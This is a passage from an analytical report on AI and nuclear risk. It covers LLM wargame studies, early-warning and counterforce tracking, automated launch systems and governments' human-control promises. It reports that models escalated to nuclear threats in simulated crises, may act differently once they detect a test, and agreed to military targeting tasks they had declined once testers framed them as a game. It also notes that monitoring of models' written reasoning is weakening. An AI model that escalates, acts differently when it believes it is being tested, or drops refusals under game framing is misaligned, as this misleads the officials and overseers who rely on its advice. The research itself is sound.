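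League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that this is too few to settle the question. But Payne's scoring rules give their suspicion some support. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. Threats against cities won little territory until one side had crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use.

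These rules made F, the loss from striking first in Schelling's problem, very small. They also penalized any model that backed down while its rival advanced, which makes it less surprising that none gave ground. The models also could not make a private bargain like the one over the American missiles in Turkey, because they could communicate only through public signals and actions.

A fixed list of options can also hide conditional bargains. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. These answers rarely contained a new idea. Most combined the listed options or attached conditions, and all 14 on arms control proposed to cooperate if the other side reciprocated. Conditional offers are a large part of real diplomacy, but most of these experiments leave them out.

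Payne's best reply is that the models behaved very differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2, playing against itself, never went beyond signalling. Payne guesses that GPT-5.2 learned restraint during the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint.

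These explanations are compatible. A model may learn from strategic texts what escalation looks like and what it can achieve, later training may make it reluctant to escalate, and an order to win may override that reluctance. League and Dawson propose running one model a few hundred times in one scenario while changing only its goals and the form of its moves. This experiment would be cheap and would do more to settle the argument than another tournament.

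### The missing human players

Payne calls his models' use of nuclear weapons remarkably high by historical standards, but this compares moves in a game with real decisions by leaders since 1945. League and Dawson point out that people in wargames are also much too inclined to act. The fair comparison would be with people playing Payne's game, but his tournament had no human players. Jensen and colleagues also left human answers out of their benchmark, because experts disagree so much that a useful sample would have to be large. These studies therefore cannot show whether a model is more dangerous than the officials it might advise.

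Panda and Reddie have a more basic objection. They see wargames as a way to study how people decide under pressure, including what they ignore and how they argue with each other, and a game played only by models provides information about models instead. They think AI would be more useful for writing scenarios, playing the adversary's advocate and analysing the notes afterwards.

League and Dawson agree that such games reveal little about how people would fight a war, but argue that governments need to know how AI behaves because they are likely to use it to help make decisions. This seems right. Payne's results are weak evidence about what a president would do in a crisis, but they are relevant to how the software a president's staff use might behave.

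### Models that recognise a test

Results from simulated crises apply to real ones only if a model would behave the same way in both. That is doubtful if the model can detect that a simulated crisis is a test or a game.

A model does not need to be very capable to recognize that a war between State Alpha and State Beta is fictional, but it is harder to say how this affects the results. The model may behave better than usual if it suspects a safety test, or worse if it thinks it is playing a game, since nobody will die. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that models that declined to find targets in drone and satellite images agreed once the testers made them think it was a game.

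These results make the simulations a poor guide to how a model would answer a plain question about a real war. But military staffs seldom ask plain questions; they plan with exercises, code names and hypothetical cases, so a model might treat a genuine request for advice as another game. That would be the opposite of the 1979 error, when NORAD's computers presented an exercise as an attack.

Researchers could look for such mistakes in the reasoning that models write down, but this may be getting less reliable. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such oversight possible are weakening. That matters for Payne's method, which relies on about 780,000 words of written reasoning. He had the models write their assessments before they chose and fed each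 assessment into the next step, so the text probably influenced the choice, but factors missing from the text may also have influenced it.

### Newer models

All three models in Payne's tournament are out of date, as are the American companies' models in Touchent's study and the GPT, Gemini and Claude versions in the benchmark. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5.2 with the GPT-6 series, Google's current models are the Gemini 4 series, and Anthropic has released several newer versions of Claude. There seems to be no published rerun of the tournament with these newer models.

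In an informal test described in the blog post *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether they would destroy an enemy missile battery to save 1,000 of their own civilians if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American and in 27 of 32 when they were Chinese. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The question did not involve using a nuclear weapon, but the results suggest that the name of a country can still greatly change a newer model's answer.

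Old models may also stay in use longer in government than elsewhere. League and Dawson expect classified wargames may have to run on models stored on an institution's own computers, which would rule out some of the most advanced ones.

### Using a model as an adviser

None of these experiments had an official read a model's advice and then make a decision, so they do not measure how far people would trust it. They do give good reasons not to rely on a single answer. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. An official who wants that advice can keep asking until he gets it, and he has a 67% chance of getting it within five tries.

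Staff could ask the model the question many times and report the full range of answers. This would reveal the inconsistency but not a consistent bias. League and Dawson compare such a bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives the same wrong weight every time. A second model from another company might help if it does not share the bias.

The wording of the request needs at least as much care. A president with seven or eight minutes to respond to a warning might ask how to prevail before time runs out. That question combines a deadline with an order to win, the two conditions that seem to have brought out the most escalation. Asking how both sides could end the crisis would probably produce more useful advice. The staff should also ask explicitly for possible concessions, since Payne's models never offered one unprompted.

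In the benchmark, models that answered a plain question almost never recommended using nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring. They recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of escalation answers. Threats can be risky even though they may seem moderate compared with a strike. The American alert of 1973, for example, angered and at first puzzled the Soviet leaders it was meant to deter.

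## AI and the incentive to strike first

A government could keep AI out of every nuclear decision and still use it in ways that make nuclear war more likely. If AI helps to find nuclear weapons that depend on concealment to survive, striking first risks less retaliation, and a frightened government needs less evidence of an attack before it has reason to fire.

In the earlier example of the fear of surprise attack, a government would lose 80 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so it had reason to strike only if it put the chance of an imminent attack above 80%. Suppose it learns to track its rival's hidden missiles and can destroy enough of them to halve the damage from retaliation. It would now lose 40 by striking first, so the threshold falls to 40/100, or 40%. If it puts the chance of attack at 50%, it would have waited before but now has reason to strike, because it would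 lose 40 by striking and 50 on average by waiting.

The rival's threshold for striking first falls too. Losing its hidden missiles would leave it unable to deter further attacks, so its loss from being struck first might rise from 100 to 125. If its loss from striking first would still be 80, its threshold drops from 80% to 64%.

To halve the damage, an attacker would have to find far more than half the missiles. A country that had 200 hidden warheads and lost 180 could still hit 20 cities. The fall from 80 to 40 therefore assumes that the attacker finds nearly all the missiles.

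### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. An attacker has to detect a truck, recognise it as a launcher, follow it, send its position to a weapon and hit it before it moves away. AI would help most with recognising and following the trucks, because satellites and drones collect far more images and radio signals than people can examine.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together only about 30% of the time over land, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Radar works at night and through cloud, and has become much cheaper. The most capable system that the Congressional Budget Office considered in 2007 had 21 large radar satellites and would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have observed fairly fast vehicles at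 most 67% of the time. A small commercial radar satellite now costs $5 million to $10 million. Each surveys about a hundredth of the area that one of the large satellites would have covered, so matching the older design would take about 2,100 of them and cost $10 billion to $21 billion before launch costs.

*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald 2021), a doctoral thesis at MIT, estimated that tracking mobile launchers would take at least 50 radar satellites and a few hundred billion dollars, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat the system anyway. Small satellites have weakened the argument about cost but not the one about countermeasures.

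In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would have travelled in what looked like an ordinary truck. If software mistook only one truck in 1,000 for a launcher, it would flag 300 false targets among 300,000 trucks. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), a summary of an interview, also lists tunnels and attacks on satellites as ways to protect launchers. The defender can also use AI to generate fake radio traffic, and Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one. States may save some of these tricks for wartime, so an attacker could not be sure that software tested in peacetime would work in a war.

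Horowitz points out that launchers also move while the attacker's weapons are in flight. After half an hour, a truck travelling at 40 km/h could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If the weapon arrived in ten minutes, the area would be about 140 square kilometres.

Pimpale, an American AI policy researcher, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime. Tracking the launchers matters once a crisis begins and they leave. Fetter and Sankaran worry that an attacker that saw crews getting ready to move might think this was its last chance to strike. Good surveillance could therefore make dispersing the launchers, a defensive step, one of the most dangerous moments of a crisis.

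### Submarines

Submarines are much harder to find. According to Stefanick's *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other.

Analysts disagree about how long submarines will remain hard to find. In 2025 an article from City St George's, a London university, suggested that AI and new sensors might make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Pimpale thinks that radar satellites could detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface, and that lasers could find submarines as deep as 200 metres. But Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even a shallow, fast submarine makes waves only 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a satellite might detect only if its operators already knew where to look. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, a submarine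 makes no detectable waves.

Sanchez, in *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, lasers and new acoustic sensors, and concluded that none would help much in finding submarines. The exception was AI that analyses passive sonar, which listens for submarines without emitting sound. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), he calls this advance evolutionary and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Software can pick a faint sound out of the noise only if the sound reaches the microphone, so the main obstacle is the physics of sea water, and the sceptics have the stronger case.

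Underwater drones might follow a submarine once someone has found it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that people probably overstate what cheap drones can do. A drone would have to keep up with the submarine and report its position, but radio waves barely travel through sea water. Stefanick adds that the same sensors and drones are easier to install and maintain near a country's own coast, so they will probably protect missile submarines before they threaten them.

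An attacker would also have to destroy all the submarines at about the same time. If it had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten submarines, and the attempts were independent, it would destroy all ten only about 35% of the time. A single survivor could carry dozens of warheads. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, with 55% accuracy. They would stop about 24 warheads if each interceptor aimed at a different one.

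### Fear of being found

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that these obstacles may be temporary. He thinks cost has done more than physics to prevent a disarming strike, and that AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. Using a $10 million interceptor against a $1 million missile is uneconomical, but it would be worthwhile if the interceptor cost $100,000. The argument depends on one country having a large lead in AI, because a rival only slightly behind could also build cheaper missiles and decoys. Cheaper satellites also would not make a slow, deep submarine visible to radar.

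Pimpale is more convincing about what governments might do before anyone has built such a system, because they act on their beliefs about a rival's sensors, right or wrong. In the example above, suppose the weaker government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival can track its missiles. It would then estimate its loss from being struck first at 112.5, halfway between 100 and 125, and its threshold for striking first would fall from 80% to about 71%.

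Such a government would probably try to protect its weapons before considering an attack. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that building more missiles is one way to offset better tracking. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) predicts that a state might put more warheads on missiles it could launch on warning if a rival showed it could hunt down launchers. That would make a deliberate first strike less attractive again but a false warning more dangerous.

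Better surveillance could also reassure governments. Fetter and Sankaran note that it makes the number and status of a rival's weapons easier to monitor, so governments have less need to guess at the worst case. Suppose a government would strike first if it put the chance of an attack at 40% or more. If clear pictures of the rival's launchers in their garages lowered its estimate from 50% to 20%, it would wait. But both sides have reason to move their launchers in a crisis, when reassurance would be most useful.

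### Faster wars and shared command systems

Armed forces want AI to help them fight faster than their opponents can respond. Horowitz explains that a government might then fear losing a conventional war, or its own leaders, before it had time to consider using nuclear weapons. It might adopt launch on warning or give commanders advance authority to fire nuclear weapons. He also gives the counterargument that nuclear planners already assume a conventional war may go badly and leave them little time.

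That answer is less persuasive where conventional and nuclear forces share radars, satellites or communications. An attacker might destroy a shared communications centre to win a conventional battle, but the victim might think the attacker was trying to prevent nuclear retaliation. Fetter and Sankaran write that American officials worry Russia or China would attack satellites early in a war to stop precision weapons, and that some of those satellites also serve nuclear forces. The Pentagon's new conventional command network will use AI to suggest actions to commanders, and the Pentagon plans to connect it with nuclear command and control where it considers this appropriate.

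The Arms Control Association accepts that planning software might assess options faster and more thoroughly than people do, but warns that poor code or incomplete data might lead the software to underestimate the risk of escalation and result in attacks on an enemy's nuclear command sites. The pace of recent wars adds to this worry. On the first day of strikes on Iran, American forces hit at least one target every 86 seconds. At that rate against a nuclear-armed country, misjudging one target in 500 would mean at least two such mistakes in 24 hours. Software could help prevent them by checking every target against a list of sites with nuclear roles, but states keep many of those roles secret.

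The same problem exists at sea. Stefanick explains that Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near home, where attack submarines and other forces guard them. An American commander hunting the attack submarines there could also threaten the missile submarines, even if nobody in Washington intended it. AI that improved sonar only slightly could increase this danger, even if it fell far short of making a disarming strike possible.

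### Perimeter

During the Cold War the Soviet Union developed a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe how it worked:

- Someone first had to activate the system.
- It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
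- If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the Soviet leadership.
- If there was no link, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

Horowitz adds that Perimeter would have fired communication rockets to pass on the launch order. He notes that experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Some form of it may still be active in Russia. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. If the usual account is right, this goes too far, because Perimeter automated the transfer of launch authority and an officer still had to use it.

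Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who expected retaliation to follow even if they died had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive. The paper also notes that two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, want the United States to build a similar system because newer weapons leave less time to respond.

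### Are automated threats more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a state could also use automation to get away with aggression. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would bring devastating retaliation. Schelling's answer was to leave something to chance, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car. A computer that launches nuclear weapons automatically might make such a threat more believable, because it would follow its program regardless of the consequences.

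They tested the idea on members of the British public and of Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear attack at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin himself decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's early warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. Both versions state that British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and the second adds that they have confirmed the AI system is on.

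The researchers randomly gave each member of the public one of the two versions. The MPs read both in random order. The second public survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12 points | Higher | No significant change, about 39% either way |
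| Support for defying it | Lower | No significant change | Down 9 points |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | Up 13 points | Higher | No significant change |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the ordinary one. But 42% to 47% supported defying Putin, depending on the version.

Schwartz and Horowitz write that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. Only the first of the three samples clearly showed both effects. The MPs were more willing to back down even though they didn't think a nuclear attack was more likely. To explain this, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or thought the system would give them a better excuse for retreating.

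An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), also compared both threats with a vaguer one that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. Both explicit threats were more credible and effective, so a leader could gain some of the benefit just by making the nuclear threat explicit. Compared with the vague threat, the automated one also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and support more military spending.

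The design probably overstates what a real leader would gain. Respondents knew from intelligence agencies that the system was on, but a real adversary might suspect a bluff. If people thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was real, and their reaction shrank in proportion, the 12-point gain would fall to 3 points.

### More deterrence or fewer errors

A real system might deter some attacks, but it could also launch by mistake. Suppose a state has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of suffering a deliberate nuclear attack, and automating retaliation would halve it. Suppose also, as in the earlier fault-tree example, that a serious false alarm happens once in ten years and that a leader would launch after one in 1,000 of them. With q as the chance that the automatic system fires on a false alarm, the annual chance of war is:

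- with a leader deciding, 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0011;
- with an automatic system, 0.0005 + 0.1 × q.

The automatic system is safer only if it fires on fewer than 6 in 1,000 false alarms (q < 0.006). To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would have to see it ignore about 500 serious false alarms without firing once. If one occurs every ten years, that would take 5,000 years. Testing with simulated alarms would be quicker, but the simulations would reflect their designers' assumptions, as early-warning software does.

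The value of q depends heavily on the trigger. Perimeter required a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and a broken link to the leadership, so sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. Putin's imaginary system would fire on early-warning data alone, so a research rocket like Norway's might set it off. But a system that requires nuclear explosions would do little to protect an invasion, because NATO could send conventional aircraft to Estonia without triggering it. To make the threat against intervention believable, a leader would need a more sensitive trigger, which would also make a mistaken launch more likely.

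Horowitz suggests that automation might especially tempt North Korea or even Pakistan, which may doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Better AI tracking by their rivals would give them more reason to doubt it, even if the tracking still did not work very well.

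## Human control and other safeguards

Most nuclear-armed governments say that people, not machines, will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise clearly rules out a computer that launches missiles by itself, but it is much less clear how it applies to software that advises the person who decides.

Governments took the usual terms from the debate about conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* explains them, partly from a Pentagon definition of 2012:

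- in the loop: the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected the target and authorised the attack;
- on the loop: the weapon can choose and attack targets by itself, but a person supervises it and can stop it;
- out of the loop: the weapon acts without any person taking part.

American launch procedure keeps the president in the loop. A system that launched after ten minutes unless the president cancelled the order would put him on the loop, and it would launch if a dead telephone line kept him from cancelling. The hypothetical automatic Russian system in Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys leaves people out of the loop.

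### A president with three options

In a hypothetical crisis, one program combines the satellite and radar data and reports that an attack is probably under way. Another estimates what the enemy wants, and a third uses both assessments to write three possible responses. The president reads them, feels no pressure from anyone, and approves the most limited strike.

The president was in the loop by the 2012 definition, since nothing would have happened without his approval. But if a good staff could have thought of 30 responses, the software left out 27 of them and the president chose from the remaining three. The 27 may have included waiting for more radar data or calling the other government.

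One objection is that presidents have always chosen from lists that other people wrote, using evidence they could not check themselves. Under current plans, the briefing takes about a minute. On this view, software would only replace one set of advisers with another.

That is partly right, but a president can ask a general how he knows something, and the general can telephone an officer who has seen the original sensor data. Separate advisers are also less likely to share a mistake than the software's three options, which all depend on one assessment. The president has real control if he can see evidence that has not passed through the software, ask for a response that is not on the list, and delay the decision. By that standard, a president with seven minutes and a list written entirely by people may not have much control either.

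### What governments have promised

The promises differ in how much of this process they cover.

| Promise | Wording | Does it allow the three-option example? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Only if people controlled the assessments |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Yes |
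| US defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Yes |
| US national report, May 2026 | a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions | Unclear; one officer approving the briefing might be enough |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably |

"Informing" is the most demanding word because it also covers the evidence and advice a leader receives. The three Western governments used it in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) point out in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the governments' conference paper also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" to gather information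 in a crisis. If AI shortened that time, the governments could break this promise even with a person approving every step.

The United States put the 2022 wording into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, then took it out before inviting other countries to join that November. An American official said consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". The wording returned in 2024 in a document from an international conference in South Korea. More than 60 countries endorsed that document, including Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers, but China and India did not.

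Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It has opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the phrase has no clear legal definition. Pakistan calls meaningful human control over nuclear decisions a principle it "supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". The Arms Control Association lists no promise on human control from Israel or North Korea.

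China's position has become less clear. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on a statement about human control that named nuclear weapons. Only a year later, a Chinese white paper on arms control promised human control of "all relevant weapons systems". Saalman notes that this was a return to the broader wording China had used in 2021. The phrase could easily include nuclear weapons, and it may be broad simply because the paper was a general one. But it lets Beijing decide which systems are relevant.

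### The United Nations resolution of 2025

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Mexican proposal, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), as its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control systems. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which the systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

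The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

The opponents did not defend automatic launches. France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, complained in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated the three governments' promise of human control. According to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), Russia thought the General Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan, which abstained, wanted the resolution to cover dangers outside command and control, and thought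 it ignored differences in how much states disclose about their systems.

Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats also opposed a companion resolution on military AI because they feared it would lead to a "global governance regime" for the technology. The three Western powers voted against a demand that they say they already meet, so they were probably objecting to other states setting the terms. Some supporters also had concerns. Zimbabwe (2025), for example, stressed that its vote for human control was not a "license" to use nuclear weapons.

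The follow-up has been modest. The resolution put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for the session that began in autumn 2026. In June 2026 governments and campaigners met in Geneva for three days under the companion resolution, the first UN gathering of this kind on military AI, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). At a UN conference on 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026).

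### Is the promise enough?

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). He was writing after Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and people from AI companies met at the Vatican in July 2026. They issued the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons, which appeals to governments, AI developers, researchers and the international community "to act now". The declaration is not binding, but it addresses the companies that build the models, whereas the UN resolution makes its demands of states.

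The critics mainly argue that AI can shape a nuclear decision without making it. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, an article from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations as examples of existing uses of AI. If AI speeds up events until people cannot keep up without it, they may have to accept its assessments. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Kimball adds that speed may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as of decisions. A president might then freely approve an option that no person had examined closely when it entered the plan.

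The promises are also vague. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) finds broad agreement on human control but no clear definition of which actions people must oversee. Governments even define nuclear command and control differently. The American definition includes planning and awareness of the situation, while in China the term refers mainly to software for technical systems. It is also hard to check whether a state keeps its promise. Satellites that can count missile silos cannot detect whether a program waits for a person's approval, and a software update could remove that step overnight.

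Supporters of a simple rule argue that it is worth having even if nobody can verify it. Leaders have a reason to keep it, since few would want a computer to start a war without them. A public rule also gives officers and engineers grounds to object to an automatic launch system, and gives legislators something specific to ask about. Mennesson and Harjani think the UN resolution can serve as a reference point for later negotiations even though it has no legal force.

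Cheating would also bring less benefit than it might seem, because a government that wanted to frighten others with an automatic system would have to tell them about it, and so break the rule openly. But the Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and a state may want an automatic system to reassure its own leaders, which does not require telling anyone else.

The reply is persuasive for automatic launches, which are easy to describe and which almost every government says it opposes. It does not answer the complaint about advice, and a popular slogan may make officials think they have dealt with the whole problem. The critics want governments to keep the rule and add more specific ones, but the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the rule into practice.

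### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. It is meant to find faults that nobody has noticed because they have not yet caused an incident. Before June 1980, for example, a reviewer might have asked why NORAD tested its lines with messages in the format of a real attack warning. A reviewer looking at AI might ask which assessments reach the president without a person checking them first, and whether two supposedly separate programs come from the same supplier.

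A government can do this without a treaty or a rival's cooperation. But it must show outsiders some of its most secret systems, and a leaked list of weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy. Armed forces may also resist because, as Sagan argued, reports of errors damage careers and budgets.

AI makes such reviews harder. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which wants them in every nuclear-armed country, warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or that anyone can test them adequately. A review done every ten years would soon be out of date for software that changes every few months. Each major change would need at least a short review of its own, which would slow the improvements that armed forces want.

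### Warning channels without shared software

Officers can guard against a fault that makes several sensors seem to agree by checking displays that show satellite and radar data before software combines it. The Joint Chiefs set a precedent for requiring this check in 1980, when they ordered that forces should not move until a sensor's own data confirmed a computer's warning. That order was much more precise than most of today's promises about AI.

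The extra displays and crews cost money, but the more serious drawback is that a stricter rule will also reject some real warnings. If each of two channels detects 99% of attacks and they fail independently, requiring them to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. Governments that doubt their forces would survive a first strike may not accept that increase.

Some defence officials could also object that the combined picture exists because single sensors are no longer good enough. A hypersonic glider might be visible only when software combines several faint tracks, so an officer who looked at one radar could wrongly conclude that nothing was there. The separate channel is therefore best at exposing false reports of a large attack with ordinary missiles, because every sensor should detect a real one. This is also the kind of false warning most likely to lead to a massive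 response.

### Testing whether software knows what it does not know

A program is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the warnings it rates at 90% should be real. If it gives that rating to 200 warnings in tests and only 120 are real, it is overconfident, and officers should treat its 90% as 60%. Testers can also check whether a program declines to answer when the data are poor. Both tests help show whether a program tends to give wrong answers with high confidence, which automation bias makes especially dangerous.

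Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little data for such tests. Calibration also depends on how common attacks are, since the same warning is far more likely to be real in a severe crisis than in a quiet period. A program that always reported a 50% chance of attack after such a warning would overstate the risk in the quiet period and understate it in the crisis.

One remedy is for the program to report how strong the evidence is and leave people to judge how likely an attack was before the warning. In the earlier example of an ordinary warning system, a warning was 990 times as likely during an attack as when there was none. Officers could combine that figure with what they know of the political situation.

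A program that often declines to guess is less useful, and staff in a hurry may turn to one that always gives an answer. Commanders would also need to decide in advance what a refusal means. If the software cannot tell whether an attack is under way, the safer rule is to have officers check the sensor data themselves, because some of them might otherwise take the lack of an answer as a sign of enemy jamming.

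### Crisis lines that leaders can trust

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because messages between them had been slow during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A crisis line today also has to withstand forged messages and attacks on communications. Leaders who suddenly lose contact with a rival may suspect that an attack is starting, so the line could send each message by several cables and satellites at once to keep a single failure from cutting the connection.

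Authentication would make forgery much harder. The sender's terminal attaches a digital signature, a code that only someone with the sender's secret key could have produced and that the recipient can check. Leaders could then ignore a convincing fake video because the official line had not confirmed it. But a signature shows only which key someone used, not whether the message is true. Kennedy's advisers could not have used one to learn whether hardliners had taken over in Moscow.

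Machine translation could give a leader a first version of a message within seconds, while human translators prepare a reliable one. But a mistake in fluent text is hard to notice, particularly in a sentence that might be a threat. The hotline's users have always sent messages in their own languages, and sending that original text along with the machine translation lets experts correct any mistakes.

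All this would be cheap compared with almost any nuclear weapon, although governments would have to staff the lines permanently and practise using them. The main objection is that the other side may not answer, as Soviet officials found when they called Beijing in 1969 and American officials found in 2009. Regular tests would at least show each side that the other's line was working and that somebody was on duty.

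### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice of rocket launches is meant to keep a harmless rocket from being mistaken for an attack. A shared digital format would let early-warning software receive notices directly, so they could not get lost on the way as Norway's did in 1995. The software could then compare each new track with the announced time, place and direction. This is one of the safest uses of automation in early warning, because it gives the crew a fact and a source they can check.

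Governments that announce missile tests in advance would reveal little except their test schedules. But advance notice cannot cover an accidental launch, such as India's launch of a BrahMos missile in 2022, so states would also need to promise to notify each other immediately when something goes wrong. Under that promise, India would have had to admit an embarrassing mistake within minutes.

An attacker might also announce a test and then launch a real strike, so crews should let a notice reassure them only while the rocket follows the announced path. Under that rule, a false notice would not disguise a large attack, though a single missile meant to blind radars might still resemble a research rocket for the first few minutes.

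### Slower launch postures

The other safeguards are each meant to stop a particular kind of mistake before it reaches a leader. A posture that does not require prompt launch lets the leader wait for more evidence, which reduces the harm from all these mistakes, including false sensor reports, bad software and forged messages. It would also help Western governments keep their promise of sufficient time to decide.

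A government could do this by changing its plans, for example by ruling out retaliation before a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack. That would be quick and cheap, but rivals could not verify it and a president could reverse it immediately. The government could instead make its missiles physically slower to fire, for example by storing the warheads separately. Rivals could inspect that, but in a crisis each side might fear that the other was putting its warheads back first, and that race could look like preparation for an attack.

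The strongest objection is Harold Brown's old argument that a rival might be more tempted to attack silos if it expected the missiles to stay in them. The earlier fault-tree example, with invented figures, gives a rough idea of how large this effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit of a slower posture. In that example, the annual chance of war from a false alarm was about 1 in 5,000. If a slower posture made leaders ten times less likely to launch on a false alarm, the chance would fall to about 1 in 50,000. The slower posture would then make war less likely overall unless it raised the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than about 1 in 5,600.

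Nobody can measure such a small change in an enemy's intentions, so the choice of whether to wait depends largely on what would survive a first strike. The case for waiting is good for the United States, whose submarines could retaliate even if it lost every silo, but weaker for a country with few or no submarines. Su, Wan and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's AI may push such countries towards launch on warning. Governments that want others to wait would therefore also have to convince those countries that their own missiles and submarines can still be hidden.
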